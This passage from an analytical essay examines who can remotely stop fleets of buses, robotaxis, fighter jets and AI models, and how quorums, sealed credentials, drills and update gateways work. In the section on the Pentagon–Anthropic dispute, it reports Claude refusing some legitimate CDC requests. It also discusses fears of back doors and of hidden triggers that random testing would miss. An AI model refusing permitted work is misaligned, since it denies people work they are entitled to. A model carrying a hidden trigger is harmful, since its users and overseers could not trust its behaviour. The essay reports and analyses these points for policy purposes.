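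The Register (2020) reported that IANA considered drilling open three deposit boxes but instead had officers send in their metal keys in tamper-evident bags. A different staff member kept each key until the ceremony on 23 April, which the officers watched by video. The team made nine months of signatures at once so it would not need another ceremony that year.

Some people in the field disliked the plan, and Myasoedov (2020) warned on a mailing list that using the officers' credentials without them would "shatter confidence" in the scheme. Kim Davies, who runs IANA, replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Davies, 2020) that confidence also rested on the proceedings being open for anyone to watch and audited by an outside firm. Myasoedov had identified a real limit of the scheme, because staff who can drill open the boxes do not strictly need the officers. But a drilled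 box is hard to hide, and the alternative was to let the signatures run out, which would have disrupted the system the key protects.

The root zone is a better model for restarting a fleet or replacing its keys than for stopping it. IANA's policy allows 30 days' notice for a ceremony, and staff can prepare signatures months ahead, but someone who has to stop a car has only seconds. For any command, an owner can still copy the root zone's practice of choosing holders from separate organisations, publicly recording who they are, and keeping a written plan for when too few of them can come.

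### Sealed emergency credentials

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out that plan. If the officers can't attend, staff postpone the ceremony. If the signatures would expire before the new date, staff arrange for the officers to send their metal keys or, failing that, drill the boxes on camera. If the key itself is lost and the holders of the recovery shares are unavailable, staff generate a temporary key and publish its public half.

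A company that runs a fleet can prepare for the same problem with a sealed credential, which a supervisor opens only if the quorum can't be reached in time. In San Francisco, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope before longer absences and said it contained the passwords. Tong handed it back unopened each time to prove he hadn't used them, so nobody checked what was inside. Even correct passwords might not have been enough. When Childs finally gave them up, the city's first attempt to log in failed, and it got in only after he explained that the login had to come from one particular device.

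An envelope also weakens the quorum, because one person can open it. Suppose a company has a two-of-five rule and adds an envelope containing the complete stop credential. A supervisor can get to it 95 per cent of the time, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that someone misuses it. The envelope cuts the chance of a failed stop from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 43,000, but raises the yearly chance of a false stop from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

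The company can limit that harm by locking away a signed command instead of a key. The holders sign a fleet-wide stop in advance, which works once and expires after a month. A thief could use it to stop the fleet but could not restart the cars or send any other command. The cars normally reject commands signed more than a few seconds earlier, so they would need an exception for this command, and should make it for no other.

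Whatever the envelope contains, the company has to test it. Suppose a changed password or an expired key makes an envelope useless about once in ten years. With yearly tests, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the envelope has a 5 per cent chance of not working when someone needs it. Monthly tests reduce that to 0.4 per cent. Each test exposes the credential, so the tester has to replace it afterwards and seal the new one in a numbered, tamper-evident bag. Opening the bag at any other time should alert all the holders.

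### Succession and drills

A quorum becomes harder to assemble as holders leave. Of the 21 people who became key holders for the root zone in 2010, only four still serve. Dan Kaminsky, who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in 2021, and his successor took over in 2022. Until then, a recovery would have needed five of the remaining six people. If each was reachable 90 per cent of the time, the chance of assembling five was 89 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when there were seven holders. With three vacancies, recovery from the shares would have been impossible.

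IANA guards against this with its list of backups and a yearly inventory, in which every holder of a recovery share must prove that they still have it. The IACR had no such check. If it had asked its trustees before voting opened to prove that they had their keys, it could at least have caught any earlier loss and issued new keys, since there were no votes to decrypt yet.

When a holder leaves, the others can replace their shares without changing the secret. In the 17-hour clock example, the owner adds 3x to each share, which changes 14, 2 and 7 to 0, 8 and 16. Any two of the new shares still give 9, but an old share combined with a new one gives a wrong answer, so the departed holder's share is useless by itself. Two old shares would still reveal the secret, so the remaining holders have to destroy their old shares. If they can't be sure that everyone has done so, the company should change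 the key itself.

For an emergency stop, the company should appoint and train deputies before it needs them, and give them credentials on the day they take over. It should also decide in advance who may appoint a new holder. If one manager can do that alone, the manager can appoint two friends and meet a quorum of two without anyone else's consent.

Regular use is the best drill because it exposes faults, as when maintenance revealed the faulty safe a day before the ceremony. A fleet-wide stop may go unused for years, so its owner has to run drills. One method is to call all five holders at once, at an unannounced time each week, sometimes at night or on a holiday, and record who answers within a minute. A year of calls gives 260 results, enough to estimate the average holder's reachability to within about four percentage points.

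The calls also reveal when holders are missing for a shared reason. If each holder is reachable 90 per cent of the time and the misses are independent, three or more people should be missing about once in two years. If it happens four times in one year, the misses have a shared cause, perhaps a weekly meeting in a basement without reception, and the company should fix that before it changes k. A few times a year, the holders who answer should also sign a real stop for a handful of parked cars, because a person can answer promptly and still have an expired token.

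## When the manufacturer holds the credential

Many modern vehicles receive software from their manufacturer over the mobile network, and anyone who can change a machine's software can usually stop the machine. A bus company can therefore choose its credential holders carefully, drill them every week, and still have its fleet shut down by someone it did not choose.

A software update replaces part of the program that runs the vehicle, and a well-designed vehicle checks the manufacturer's digital signature before installing it. Whoever holds the manufacturer's private key can sign a program that never lets the motor turn, so the key is in effect a stop credential. Diagnostic access can stop a vehicle more directly, since a technician testing a battery remotely may need to switch parts of it off. An ordinary connected bus can therefore have the credential, link, receiver and actuator of a remote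 shutdown system even though nobody meant to build one. It probably lacks a planned safe state, so it might halt wherever it lost power.

The manufacturer can send a shutdown command long before it takes effect. An update installed in March could contain an instruction to shut down in October, and an owner who cut the link in September would not prevent the shutdown. A careless manufacturer could also stop a whole fleet by accident with one faulty update.

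### The Oslo bus test

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in 2025 at an isolated site inside a mountain. One was new and made by the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was three years old and made by the Dutch manufacturer VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, the testers wanted to know whether the cameras could leak pictures and whether the supplier could affect the bus remotely.

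The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive updates by radio, but the Yutong bus could. Its mobile connection, which used a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The platform's provider has since fixed them. Such flaws matter because an intruder on an update platform may gain the same access as the manufacturer.

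Ruter does not claim to have found a command designed to stop buses, or to have stopped one through the SIM card. ScandAsia reported that Yutong had legitimate access to the power system for maintenance. According to Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), the systems were not hidden as one would expect a secret back door to be.

The test also can't show that Chinese buses are riskier than European ones, because it compared one bus of each make, and the European one was older. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* attributes the risk to wireless updates and says a new Mercedes bus has them too. Tesla introduced wireless updates in its Model S in 2012, according to CBT News.

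Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". It said the unit with the mobile connection has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It also said updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. routeone quotes Pelican, which imports the buses to Britain, as saying Yutong can't change, update or slow a bus without the owner's involvement.

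This reply only partly answers Ruter. A bus without power stops even if nobody can reach its propulsion controls, and Yutong's list of protected systems leaves out the battery. Yutong says operators can heat or cool the cabin remotely, so some outside commands probably reach equipment that draws on the battery. Ruter and Yutong disagree more directly about consent, since Ruter describes the manufacturer's access to each bus as direct. An outsider would need to know whether the bus itself blocks updates the operator hasn't approved, or whether Yutong merely promises to ask.

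Removing the SIM card would block a remote stop but also disable other connected services, according to Sustainable Bus' *Denmark examines potential cybersecurity gap in Chinese-made electric buses, The Guardian reports*. Ruter, which has more than 100 Yutong buses according to Fortune (2025), chose to keep the connection and control it. All outside traffic to the critical systems passes through one point, so Ruter can isolate the bus, or delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reach it. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure.

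### The F-35 and dependence on the supplier

In March 2025 a rumour spread that the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s* reported that the rumour followed President Trump's announcement that the United States would halt military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Canada, which had ordered 88 of the aircraft, was reviewing its contract, and Gizmodo reported that Portugal's defence minister had also expressed doubts.

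The Pentagon office that runs the programme responded on 18 March that "there is no kill switch" and that agreements ensure all operators can sustain and fly their aircraft, according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch. But the assurance that operators can sustain and fly their aircraft depends on agreements, which a government can break.

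TWZ argued that the United States could hobble the aircraft without a switch, because the manufacturers keep important rights to technical data and most of the supply chain depends on American companies. Gizmodo went further and argued that the aircraft's dependence on American software amounts to a switch.

In a war, a switch could ground every aircraft within minutes, perhaps in the middle of a mission, while a refusal to send parts would ground them gradually. Suppose an air force has 88 aircraft, and each can fly for six months on average before it needs a part that only the supplier can provide. If the need arises at random, about 74 would still be flying after one month, 32 after six months and 12 after a year. Taking parts from grounded aircraft would keep more of the fleet flying. Aircraft with old software could still fly, but they might not recognise new enemy radars.

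A third country could also steal the credential for a switch, but not the power to withhold parts. In that respect dependence resembles Zittrain's expiring authorisation for tanks, except that a besieged crew could receive his renewal by voice radio, while spare parts have to be physically delivered. Canada can reduce its dependence by stockpiling parts, negotiating for technical data or buying a second type of aircraft, but not by searching the F-35 for a hidden receiver.

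### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The difference between a switch and dependence also arose in the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

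Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable the model or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the model might contain back doors.

Anthropic replied that it had no means of doing so. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) found that the government had not rebutted this. Once Anthropic has handed over a model and the Pentagon has deployed it, the company can't access it, change it, shut it down or see what users ask it. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before use. By then the government had backed away from the claim about back doors and was relying on its distrust of the company. The judge ruled that the measures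 were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism.

On these facts, Claude had no remote shutdown because it had no link to its supplier, Anthropic. The two restrictions on its use were only contractual. Michael later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. Exceptions would then have required both parties' consent, but Anthropic had no technical means to enforce that rule.

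Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, in a separate case under another law. The majority in the 2–1 ruling found that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered within the contract, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic admits building restrictions into the model, and held that the company's motives did not matter.

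The rulings conflict less on the facts than in their results. Anthropic can't stop a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it decides what the next one will refuse to do. Built-in restrictions can hamper a government user even when nobody intends it. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve this.

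The Pentagon's tests protect well against a model that refuses whole classes of work, but much less well against one with a hidden trigger. If a model failed on one request in a million, it would pass 10,000 randomly chosen tests 99 per cent of the time. This limitation applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can read.

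The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the September ruling does not bar other agencies from using Claude.

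### Chinese robotaxis in London

Baidu's Apollo Go, whose cars blocked roads in Wuhan, began testing in the London borough of Brent on 28 July 2026. Fleetpoint's *Baidu and Lyft begin London robotaxi testing* reports that the cars carry safety operators for now and that a public service could start in 2027. Passengers will book through Freenow, a taxi app owned by the American company Lyft. PoliticsHome reported that Heidi Alexander, then transport secretary, had welcomed Baidu's plans for London as a "vote of confidence", while MPs and peers from several parties urged caution.

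The brand on the app does not show who can stop the car. Syrytczyk, in *A thousand Chinese Robotaxis could lock down London*, notes that nobody has said publicly whether Baidu or its American partners will be able to send updates. He describes the same uncertainty in Zagreb, where the Croatian company Verne runs a service with cars and software from China's Pony.ai. Regulators could settle this by requiring each applicant to name every company that can sign an update or send the car a command.

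Syrytczyk overstates one part of his case when he writes that Ruter found kill switches buried in its buses. His preferred model, the Swiss public transport operator PostAuto, is more useful. PostAuto plans to run Baidu's cars from 2027. It will own them, control their operation and be free to take them apart, and the remote staff must work in Switzerland and hold Swiss driving licences. This arrangement protects well against misuse by remote staff, but less well against a bad update unless PostAuto also controls what the cars install.

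The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy*, published on 2 November 2026, calls for a ban on high-risk connected technology in critical national infrastructure and stronger regulation of the data that vehicles exchange with foreign entities. The MPs regard remote driving functions as a potential risk to life, according to Antena 3's *Interziceți mașinile chinezești care pot spiona Marea Britanie*.

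Infobae's *Comité británico pide prohibir la tecnología china en infraestructura crítica* (2026) reports that the recommendation focuses on vehicles used by the government, armed forces and emergency services, and calls for replacing the equipment gradually. The government prefers to assess each supplier rather than list risky countries, but the MPs object that a company can evade such checks by trading under another name. A list of countries would also be hard to apply, because Chinese companies produce up to 79 per cent of the world's cellular modules, the parts that connect machines to mobile networks, and many are inside products from other countries.

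The United States goes much further, already restricting connected vehicles with links to China. A bill to write those rules into law and extend them to other foreign adversaries reached the House in May (Vimal, 2026, *US bill seeks to codify curbs on Chinese connected vehicles*). The Senate's version passed its committee in July. House Select Committee on China (2026) summarises it as a ban on importing, making or selling connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. *Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026) lists "remote takeover of vehicles" as one reason for the bill. Its other reasons are spying and subsidised competition, so support for the bill is not a good measure of how likely a remote takeover is.

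### What the buyer can do

Every remedy that limits the supplier's access can also delay or block a repair.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What still gets through | Cost in safety updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer holds the only signing key | The supplier installing anything by itself | A stop hidden in software that the buyer signs | The buyer must sign every repair, and a lost key blocks them all |
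| Supplier and buyer must both sign | Either one acting alone | The same hidden stop | Each repair waits for the slower of the two |
| Updates pass through the buyer's gateway | Direct commands and surprise updates | A timed stop inside an approved update | Each repair waits while the buyer examines it |
| Independent engineers inspect the source code | Hidden functions that they recognise | A deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake | Each repair needs a new review |
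| The buyer excludes the supplier | That supplier's access, once the machines are gone | The same access for the replacement supplier | Machines still in service may get no more repairs |

Buyer-held keys suit an army or a large city. A company with 20 buses would probably store the key badly. If it lost the key, as the cryptographers' trustee did, its buses could never accept another update. Small operators could share a service that checks and signs updates for all of them, but that service could then stop every member's fleet.

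Requiring signatures from both the supplier and the operator keeps the supplier's knowledge in the process and is the better rule for most civilian updates. But an emergency stop can't wait for an engineer in another time zone, so the operator should be able to stop its own buses alone. The supplier should need the operator's agreement to stop them.

Neither signing rule protects the buyer much if the supplier's own software checks the signatures, because one bad update could remove the check. A separate gateway that the buyer controls, like the one Ruter is developing, avoids this problem as long as the vehicle has no second connection. In a crisis, the buyer can also close the gateway to stop new commands from arriving.

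How long a gateway should hold an update depends on what the update repairs. Suppose a fault causes one serious accident in every 10,000 bus-days. If 100 buses wait 14 days for the repair, they run for 1,400 bus-days and have a 13 per cent chance of at least one such accident. With a one-day limit for urgent repairs, the chance falls to 1 per cent. The supplier could mark a malicious update as urgent, so the operator should install urgent updates on a few buses first.

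Vehicles that can't receive wireless updates are safer from a remote shutdown, but their software takes longer to fix. Infobae reports that the Yutong buses sold in Britain can't be updated wirelessly, and Syrytczyk puts their number at about 700. If each update took a technician an hour, five technicians working 40-hour weeks would need three and a half weeks to update them all.

Source inspection is the only remedy in the table that can find a timed stop before the vehicle installs it. The inspectors also have to confirm that the program in the vehicle comes from the code they read, which they can do by building that code themselves and comparing the result with the vehicle's program. Inspection would not work for an AI model like Claude, because a model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. The buyer of a model has to rely on testing and on keeping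 a copy of a version it trusts.

Excluding a supplier makes sense where a hostile government could compel it and a shutdown would do serious harm, as with ambulances or military lorries. It is a poor general policy because an ally's supplier may hold the same power, as with the F-35, and intruders can break into any manufacturer's servers. It is also hard to apply to vehicles already on the road because, as the Institute for Energy Research points out, replacing software written for one vehicle is risky. A gradual replacement like the one British MPs propose avoids some of this risk, provided the old supplier keeps sending repairs until the last vehicle is retired.

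### When the supplier's control protects the public

Manufacturers have a serious argument for keeping some control, because they see faults across all their customers' vehicles and may learn of a dangerous battery months before any one operator does. They can also act faster. DJI closed the hole in its robot vacuums with two automatic updates in three days, while KARR's customers had to install their repair by hand. An operator that loses money whenever its buses stand still may also be tempted to put off a repair.

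In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic made a similar argument, but about a use of its model rather than a fault in it. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most buyers. But the developer doesn't know the military situation, and the public doesn't elect its managers or engineers.

These arguments justify giving the supplier a say, but not a stop command that it can use alone and without the owner's knowledge. For civilian vehicles, a reasonable compromise would be to require approval from any two of the manufacturer, the operator and the safety regulator of the country where the vehicles run for contested updates and for stops that the operator opposes. The manufacturer and the regulator could then take buses with defective brakes off the road over the operator's objection. If the manufacturer went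 bankrupt, the operator and the regulator could still approve a repair from someone else. The regulator would need staff on call at night and engineers who can judge the evidence, which few transport regulators have today.

Armed forces are unlikely to accept an outside regulator with a vote on their weapons. A supplier that wants to prevent a dangerous use must therefore act before delivery, by refusing the sale, setting contract conditions or building in limits that the buyer knows about and can test.
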